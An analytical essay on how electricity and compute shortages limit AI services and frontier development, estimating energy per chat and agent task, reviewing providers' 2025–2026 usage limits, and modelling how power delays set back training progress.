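Usage limits mostly affect heavy users, while higher prices deter the people who gain least from the service. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* expects companies to end the shortage eventually by raising prices. A company can also delay features that need a lot of computing, which takes nothing away from existing users but slows the spread of new uses. Or it can close sign-ups, the only one of these measures that directly limits the number of users.

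### What one gigawatt can serve

A site that draws 1 GW all day uses 24 GWh, or 24 billion Wh. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, so the site could answer

24 billion ÷ 0.6 = 40 billion messages a day

An AI agent uses far more because it carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts an agent request that involves reasoning at about 50 Wh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The same site could then handle

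24 billion ÷ 50 = 480 million agent tasks a day

The estimate of 0.6 Wh per message includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the site could answer more than 40 billion messages. The estimate of 50 Wh per task covers only the GPUs, so the site could complete fewer than 480 million tasks. In *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, Google's total energy per prompt is 1.72 times the energy of the AI chips alone. Epoch AI's figures for a GB200 site at peak give a ratio of 2.44. With these ratios, a 50 Wh task needs 86 to 122 Wh in total, so the site could complete 200–280 million tasks.

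Some agent tasks use even more electricity. Zeke Hausfather of the payments company Stripe logged eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and published the results in Skeptical Science. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote only about 0.4% of these tokens. About 96% were earlier material that the agent reread at each step, which takes much less energy than processing new text. His best estimate was 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290 Wh) and about 600 Wh for a median session.

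| Use | Energy | What the estimate covers | Number a day from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh | Servers, cooling and losses | 71 billion |
| Message to a free chatbot (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Also a share of developing the model | 40 billion |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | Servers, cooling and losses | 5.1 billion |
| Agent request with reasoning (Our World in Data) | 50 Wh | GPUs only | 480 million |
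| The same request, adjusted | 86–122 Wh | The whole site | 200–280 million |
| Task given to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 Wh | Servers, cooling and losses | 160 million |
| Heavy user's median session (Skeptical Science) | 600 Wh | Data centre electricity, estimated from tokens | 40 million |

The chat figures are fairly solid, since Bahi found that five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agreed within a factor of 1.8. The agent figures are much weaker, because all six agent estimates in the database come from just two analysts, Hausfather and Couch. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) studied his own sessions with Claude Code, and Hausfather's article gives Couch's median as only 41 Wh. Hausfather attributes the gap between their figures to how people use the tool, since his own sessions often ran several agents on large data projects. *Towards Energy-Efficient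 Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review from November, says the energy use of agents "remains largely unexplored".

All the daily totals are also upper limits, because they assume the site runs at full power day and night. If it ran at 60–80% of full power, the average Epoch AI reports for data centres, the totals would fall by 20–40%.

### Heavier tasks and falling energy per task

Simple chat needs little power. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the agency's 2026 report, calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a short AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. That is an average of less than 0.5 GW, or about half the power of one of today's largest data centers.

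Agents change the scale of demand. Bahi gives a simple rule for converting personal use into power:

average power in GW = Wh per person per day ÷ 24, for a billion people

If a billion people each sent ten short chat messages a day, serving them would take 0.14 GW on average. If each person instead gave a coding agent ten tasks a day, it would take about 63 GW, twice the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Few people work that way now, but a company can run short of serving capacity without gaining users if its existing users move from chat to agents.

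Efficiency gains let the same amount of power serve more AI requests. According to the IEA, better software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. Google reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year. But the IEA also says that reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

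A user who moves from a short chat answer to a 150 Wh agent task uses about 440 times as much energy. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would take a little over two and a half years to offset that increase. It might take longer, because the fastest published gains are for short text prompts, and agents may not benefit as much. Developers can also use the savings to offer larger models or longer reasoning.

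So far, growth in AI use has outweighed the energy saved per task. The IEA reports that electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold, those sites did about 15 times as much work. Major providers reported three times as many active users over roughly the same period, so the work done per user would have risen about fivefold. This estimate is rough because the same sites also train models, but it suggests that heavier use per person added more to demand than new users did.

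The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030. It also considers faster growth in the next few years less likely than before because of bottlenecks in grid connections, equipment and chips. Efficiency gains are most valuable to providers facing these bottlenecks, because better software can increase an existing site's output within weeks, long before a new site could open.

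### Providers that limited use, 2025–2026

Several companies have rationed AI services, but few have blamed electricity. In spring 2025, OpenAI delayed product releases and disabled features. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s growing pains expose infrastructure limits that threaten the entire AI industry* quotes Sam Altman warning users to expect "stuff to break, and slowdowns". It attributes the problems to overwhelming demand and network limitations, not a lack of power.

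OpenAI again had to choose whom to serve first when it released GPT-5 that August. The Stack reports that Altman spoke of "capacity tradeoffs" and published an order of priority. OpenAI would first ensure that paying ChatGPT users got more total usage than before the launch. It would then serve business customers who use its models through their own software, up to the capacity it had already promised them. He described a shortage of computing capacity, which could mean a shortage of either chips or power.

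On 26 March 2026, Anthropic announced that users would reach its five-hour usage limits sooner between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The change applied to the free, Pro and Max plans and did not affect weekly limits. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes an employee who said the aim was to manage growing demand. Anthropic did not cite power or chips as a reason. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), about 7% of users would hit limits they would previously have avoided, compared with about 2% of users on the most expensive plan.

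In May, Anthropic stopped reducing Claude Code's limits at peak hours on the Pro and Max plans and doubled the tool's five-hour limits on its paid plans. It credited its recent computing deals, especially the one for SpaceX's first Colossus site, which would add more than 300 MW and 220,000 GPUs within a month. If each agent task uses 150 Wh, 300 MW could power 48 million tasks a day.

This is the clearest case of extra capacity leading directly to looser limits. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had been short of power, because SpaceX supplied working chips and electricity together. Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon, so a power shortage there could have contributed to the March limits, but Anthropic did not say so in its announcements.

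GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, went further in April 2026 by pausing new sign-ups for three of its Copilot programming plans, tightening usage limits and removing Anthropic's Opus models from the cheaper Pro plan. Anyone who wanted Opus then had to buy a more expensive plan, which amounts to a price rise for those users. GitHub attributed the changes to agents that run for long periods and work in parallel, and said a handful of requests could cost more than a customer's monthly fee.

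GitHub mentioned neither power nor chips, and its explanation mixes two problems. It said the new use was straining its infrastructure, but a flat fee would lose money on heavy users even if capacity were plentiful. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics* treats the change mainly as a sign that unlimited AI at a fixed price is ending. On that reading, extra power would have done little to preserve the old plans.

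An AI service can also run short of capacity because its operator mismanages the chips it has. After one ChatGPT failure, OpenAI reported that some conversations had too little capacity available. Engineers began adding capacity at 7:26 a.m. and had fully restored the service by 7:47. Nobody can build a power plant or install a new cluster in 21 minutes, so OpenAI must already have had working chips that it could assign to those conversations.

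Amazon is the main exception. Discussing the cloud division's supply limits on an earnings call, an executive said "the single biggest constraint is power", followed by chips and server components, according to TipRanks. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes the company as saying it was not constrained "in any way" in buying Nvidia's chips. These statements, along with the racks Amazon has reportedly stored while it waits for power, are good evidence that electricity has limited what the company can sell.

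Amazon's results suggest how much a power shortage affects sales. The company says it added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and still could not meet all demand. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reports that in July 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the shortfall to last through 2027. Although the shortage limited sales, the cloud division's revenue was 37% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, according to Fortune (2026).

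Amazon's unfilled orders reached $496 billion, almost three years of revenue at the current rate. But this backlog overstates unmet demand, because many customers sign contracts for capacity they want only in later years. Customers also want more than AI hardware. Two have asked to buy Amazon's entire 2026 supply of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that agents also need such processors to run programs and coordinate their steps.

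### Serving from distant sites

A provider can work around a local power shortage by serving users from somewhere else. Agents are often well suited to this because users don't wait for every word. Hausfather's agent made about 12 model calls per prompt. If each call travelled from New York to Claude in Abu Dhabi and back, the round trips would add about 1.3 seconds in total to a task that may take several minutes.

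Some agent tasks can also wait for hours. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) proposes running agents according to how much carbon the electricity supply emits at the time. A provider could use similar software to send tasks to wherever power is available.

Moving a task to another site halfway through is less attractive. An agent saves energy by re-reading stored context, which Hausfather assumes takes a tenth as much energy per token as processing new text. If a provider moved the task without the stored context, the new site would have to process it all again, so choosing a site at the start and staying there would use less energy.

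AI services are harder to run from another location when they need an almost immediate response, as live speech and robots do, or when data laws tie them to one place. Anthropic plans to add serving capacity in Asia and Europe partly for customers in finance, healthcare and government. A power shortage in one country could delay AI use in its banks and hospitals even if the provider had spare chips elsewhere. Most consumer chat and much programming work do not have these limits.

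### Whether capacity explains the pace of adoption

AI use has grown fast by some measures. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and revenue at the fastest-growing frontier developer rose about tenfold a year. The IEA reports that major providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year.

Firms have taken up AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18% of firms used it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, a growth rate of about 35% a year. The measures are hard to compare, because the survey counts a firm the same way whether it sends a few messages a week or runs agents all day. It can therefore miss a large rise in use within firms that have already adopted AI.

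A firm needs very little power to start using AI. If 100 million workers each sent 20 chatbot messages a day at 0.6 Wh per message, all within eight working hours, the messages would require 150 MW during those hours, about as much as the cluster that trained Grok 3. A shortage of electricity can hardly explain why most American firms don't use AI at all.

A power shortage could well explain why firms that already use AI don't use it more. If the same workers each gave an agent ten tasks a day, at 150 Wh per task, they would need almost 19 GW during working hours, more than half the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. A shortage therefore limits how heavily people use AI much more than how many people use it.

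A shortage could affect firms that never reach a usage limit by raising the price of computing. At $83.40 per MWh, the electricity for a 150 Wh task costs just over one cent. Epoch AI's cost model gives about 18 cents with chips and buildings included. At the $25–40 million a year per megawatt that SpaceX has charged for scarce capacity, the same task would cost roughly 50 to 85 cents. Firms would barely notice higher electricity prices, but an increase this large in the price of computing could make many routine tasks not worth automating.

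Unreliable service or wrong answers also give firms a reason to limit their use of AI. Extra capacity would shorten queues and let agents check their own work more often, but it can't guarantee correct results. Employees may still have to review them, which takes time and reduces the savings.

Firms also have to train staff, organise their data and change how people work. In an IEA survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI. The agency also mentions fragmented data and worries about privacy and cybersecurity. A survey of one industry can't represent the whole economy, and energy companies may have unusually strict security needs. But giving AI providers more electricity wouldn't remove any of these barriers.

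The best argument that electricity limits deployment comes from the supply side. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that physical bottlenecks are limiting how fast data centres can expand, and Amazon says it has customers it cannot serve. Bahi makes the stronger claim that electricity supply now limits how fast companies can deploy AI, but the database measures energy per task and doesn't test this. Unmet demand shows that some customers would use more AI, but not whether they are firms new to AI or existing customers who want to run more agents. The growth in use per person suggests that many are existing customers.

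Evidence that power shortages slow AI adoption would have to link delays in getting electricity to changes in use. A provider might list the sites where it has chips ready but no power, then raise its usage limits as each site is connected. Customers whose data must stay in a region with a power shortage might adopt AI more slowly than similar firms elsewhere. Researchers could also survey firms on whether a provider had refused them capacity and how much more AI they would use at last year's prices.

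Amazon's expansion offers a partial test of whether power is limiting AI use. The company is on course to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. If stored racks go into service as sites get power and existing customers quickly fill them, electricity was limiting heavy use. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by about half a percentage point a month despite the added capacity, something other than power was setting that pace.

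## How far a delay in power would set back the frontier

A company that gets its electricity a year late doesn't fall a full year behind, because chips and algorithms keep improving while it waits. Researchers combine computing power with the gains from better algorithms in a measure called effective compute. If training runs stay the same length,

growth in effective compute = growth in power × growth in chip efficiency × growth in algorithmic efficiency

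Chip efficiency is the computation a chip performs per unit of energy. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computation to train an equally capable model.

### A one-year freeze

Suppose that the power of frontier runs doubles every year, chip efficiency grows 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4-fold a year. If power stays the same for a year and the other two keep improving, growth falls to 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold. The company ends the year with half the effective compute it would otherwise have had. At its usual pace, it would need

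ln 2 ÷ ln 8.4 = 0.33 years, or about four months

to make up the missing factor of two. When power starts growing again at the old rate, the company stays about four months behind its original path.

Without algorithmic gains, effective compute would normally grow 2.8-fold a year, and the same freeze would set the company back about eight months. If the company keeps its old chips during the freeze while algorithms improve, it falls about six months behind. The growth rate of power affects the result less. The setback is 4.3 months with the 2.2-fold growth of recent years and 4.8 months with the 2.6-fold growth that EPRI forecasts.

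In this example, each month of delay in power sets the frontier back by about a third of a month, so a six-month delay sets it back by about two months. A model that has to wait for power to train is still a full six months late, but its developer can use the time to improve the design or train a smaller model elsewhere.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three factors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence points to fast progress, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

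Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability rises with computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so

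yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6-fold

The answer depends heavily on which generation supplies *k*. Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold gain, Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, and the full range is 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9-fold.

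Several other estimates are lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds gains of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can account for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5-fold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

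The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least computation, and finds efficiency gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measures how quickly low-compute models catch up, which may be faster than developers can improve the most capable models.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Setback from a one-year power freeze |
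|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 4.7 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 2.9–4.8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 3.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 2.9 months (1.7–8.1) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 2.6 months (1.8–3.9) |
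| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.6–2.2 months |

The setback varies much less than the estimated gains used to calculate it. A 60-fold gain is more than 37 times as large as a 1.6-fold gain, but it shortens the setback only from 5.5 months to 1.6 months.

The capability scale allows a second check. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year and would still have risen by about 0.3 if training computation had not grown. A year without growth in computation would therefore set the frontier back about five and a half months. The range around the 0.3 estimate, 0.1 to 0.5 points, gives a delay of one to ten months. A freeze in power should cause a shorter delay, because better chips would still add some computation.

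Even a short setback could matter a great deal to one company. The ten best models in the same data were within about 0.2 points of one another, which is equal to a little over four months of progress. If a freeze hit only the leading developer, that company could fall to the back of the group.

### Fewer experiments

The four-month estimate assumes that algorithms improve just as quickly when power stops growing. But researchers test new algorithms on the same kinds of chips used for training, and a company short of power may cut those experiments to protect its largest training run.

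Whitfill and colleagues model the case in which experiments are the only limit on research:

rate of improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the computing used for experiments. The constant β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps. In the long run, *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*, so halving the growth rate of experimental computing would also halve the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

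In the earlier example, computing normally grows 2.8-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. If computing for experiments grew only 1.4-fold a year, from better chips alone, the annual algorithmic gain would fall to about 1.4-fold under this model.

| Where power stops growing for a year | Growth in effective compute | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8.4-fold | None |
| The largest run only | 4.2-fold | 3.9 months |
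| Experiments only | 4.0-fold | 4.2 months |
| Both | 2.0-fold | 8.1 months |

On these assumptions, a company gains almost nothing by cutting experiments to protect its largest training run. The next model comes out on schedule, but later models are weaker because researchers have found fewer improvements to use in them.

The model probably overstates the harm from a one-year freeze, because algorithmic progress would take some months to slow down and, as Whitfill and colleagues accept, may depend on researchers' labour as well as computing. They also tested only part of their theory. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models trained with more computation could complete longer tasks, roughly as they had predicted. That supports their assumption about training, but not their assumption that experiments limit the discovery of better algorithms.

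Some separate evidence suggests that better algorithms depend on large amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate.

Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which modern language models use, saved much more, and the saving grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a more demanding one. They attribute 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to a better balance between model size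 and data, both of which help more at larger scales.

If that pattern holds for newer algorithms, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from growing computation. A freeze would then remove some of the gain even if researchers could run every experiment they wanted. But the largest models in these tests had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to far larger runs. Their main example also dates from 2017, so it is weak evidence about recent gains from reinforcement learning.

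### Whether scarcity encourages efficiency

A shortage might instead push researchers to find savings they would otherwise have ignored. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that scarcity will make companies focus more on serving models efficiently. There is room for such gains. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

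Faster serving helps training by freeing chips for research and speeding up rollouts, but it doesn't directly reduce the computation needed for pretraining. To cancel the one-year freeze, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 6-fold that year instead of 3-fold. A shortage may change what developers work on, but it seems unlikely to double the yearly gain, because developers in a close race already have strong reasons to look for savings of that size.

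### Lost customers and later investment

A power shortage that limits serving can also affect training through a company's finances. Frontier developers pay for new computing partly by promising future payments to lenders and suppliers, and growing revenue makes those promises more believable. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW of computing for frontier developers in this way through 2028. Lenders would have less reason to support such plans if a shortage drove customers away.

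Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported in April that frequent outages were pushing some of Anthropic's business customers to competitors. According to Axios, developers must often buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. They risk reducing their profits if they buy too much and keeping customers waiting if they buy too little.

Suppose a company goes six months without 100 MW it needs to serve its models. At Anthropic's highest reported revenue of $50 million a year per megawatt, it would lose $2.5 billion in sales. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the lost sales would have paid for 50 MW. The company would probably have spent some of the money on salaries and other costs, but lenders might also have added to it. The effect on training would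 come later, since new sites take a year or more to build.

An industry-wide shortage also raises prices, which partly offsets the lost sales. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year at current prices, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain. GPU rental prices had risen about 30% this year by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If every provider is short of power, customers have few better alternatives and providers earn more from each megawatt. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, even though the company was limiting use. A shortage is therefore likely to damage investment most when it affects one company but not its rivals.

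### AI systems that do research

Developers also use their own models for research, which requires the same kind of capacity as serving customers. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Epoch AI found that this use, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about once a month.

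Researchers' use of AI still takes little power. A thousand researchers each spending $600 a day would use about $220 million of AI output a year. If customers pay $50 million a year for the output of each megawatt, that use would take 4 or 5 MW, which a company could easily protect during a shortage. Eight more doublings would bring it to more than 1 GW. Growth at that rate can't continue for long, but research agents could compete seriously with customers for capacity well before it stops.

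The more AI agents speed up research, the more a shortage of them would slow the frontier. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from frontier AI, wants to know whether capabilities are about to grow faster. Its paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces several simple models of how agents speed up research.

If AI agents raised algorithmic gains to tenfold a year without needing more experiments, a one-year freeze in the power for training would set the frontier back by only about two and a half months. A freeze that also limited the agents could cause a much longer delay, because the company would lose the extra gains they would have produced. And if the best ideas need large experiments, more agents would help less, because their ideas couldn't be tested until chips were available.

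### Forecasts for the years to 2030

Epoch AI forecasts that power will add months rather than years to construction, which implies a modest setback. On the figures used here, a delay of three to nine months would set the frontier back one to three months, or two to six if algorithmic progress also slowed. The forecast assumes that companies will keep investing heavily and pay extra to get power quickly.

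Companies can also spread capacity across several sites, so that a delay at one need not hold up the others. The five data centres financed for Anthropic range from 168 to 430 MW, and Epoch AI reports that several have different developers. Those developers already control grid connections, permits and equipment.

Frontier developers also have room to grow faster than the world's power supply. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity used less than half of the world's AI capacity between them at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's AI computing and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry.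 Epoch AI expects frontier growth to slow at that point but sees no reason to expect a "wall".

Forecasts that AI growth will stop before 2030 should be read carefully. The research company Gartner expects the power demand of the world's data centres to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030, and its press release predicts no halt (Gartner, 2026). *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*, a June 2026 TechRadar article based on Gartner's forecast, nevertheless reported that power demand might halt AI advances within a few years (Amir, 2026).

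In the release, Gartner does warn that new data centres will need more power by 2030 than grids can provide, and one of its analysts says that power already constrains AI capacity. But Gartner is comparing supply with what developers would like to build, so its forecast allows for rapid growth despite a shortage. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) expected data centres' electricity use to double by 2030, whereas its later June figures imply growth of about 2.7-fold. Both forecasts cover every kind of data centre, and neither estimates how much power frontier training will get.

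A gradual slowdown is more plausible than a halt, and it could set back the frontier more than one late power connection. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Second and Ho (2025) attribute the slowdown to larger projects taking longer. Whitfill and colleagues instead used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. They projected that this slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete month-long human tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

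In Ho and colleagues' model, the projected slowdown comes from spending, not a lack of electricity, but slower growth in power would have the same effect. The projected dates may be too late because they extend a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

### Whether growth can continue in the 2030s

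Small generators and spare grid capacity may keep delays short until 2030, but they are less likely to do so in the decade after. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold increase would take them to 500 GW in 2035, almost 40% of America's present generating capacity.

Horton, a former British government energy official, argues that the equipment for this would have to be ordered years ahead. Large gas turbines now commonly take more than five years to arrive, and high-voltage transformers have recently taken at least five. Solar panels and batteries are quick to manufacture, but Horton thinks that without such transformers they could supply only sites of around 100 MW. Delays have already begun. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of data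 centre campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

A five-year wait doesn't rule out 500 GW by 2035, since equipment ordered in 2029 could still arrive in time. But manufacturers have to expand before they know whether the demand will last. Horton gives the example of ABB, a large transformer manufacturer. American utilities and developers added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but demand then disappeared, and ABB closed factories and cut 10% of its transformer staff. Manufacturers that remember this may want firm orders or advance payment, which AI companies could provide if they were confident enough about the 2030s.

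The estimate of 500 GW is less reliable than the argument about lead times. It starts from 5 GW, the same as EPRI's baseline, which looks too low compared with the later estimate of 30 GW worldwide. If half of that 30 GW was in the United States, reaching 50 GW in 2030 would take only a 3.3-fold increase, and the same growth from 2030 to 2035 would bring the total to about 170 GW. A tenfold increase from the higher starting point would bring the total to 150 GW by 2030.

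Horton's figure also assumes a huge rise in investment. At Huang's upper estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 450 GW would cost $22.5 trillion, or $4.5 trillion a year from 2030 to 2035. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of the American economy. It argues that frontier developers can't maintain their recent growth for long unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, a lack of investment might limit new data centres before a lack of electricity does.

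Horton describes three possible futures. AI companies could invest in energy early enough to keep growing. The United States could decide that more capable models are not a priority, perhaps as part of a global slowdown. Or growth could slow without anyone choosing it. The table shows the estimated setback to the frontier in the third case, compared with growth from 50 GW to 500 GW. The estimates use the earlier figures for chips and algorithms and assume that power for frontier runs grows in line with the national total.

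| American AI power in 2035 | Setback if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Setback if algorithms slow with computing |
|---|---|---|
| 250 GW | 4 months | 10 months |
| 100 GW | 10 months | 2 years |
| 50 GW, no growth after 2030 | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |

Developers could reduce these setbacks by giving frontier training runs a larger share of their American power or by training abroad. Giving training a larger share would leave less power to serve customers, whose payments would have to justify much of the investment.
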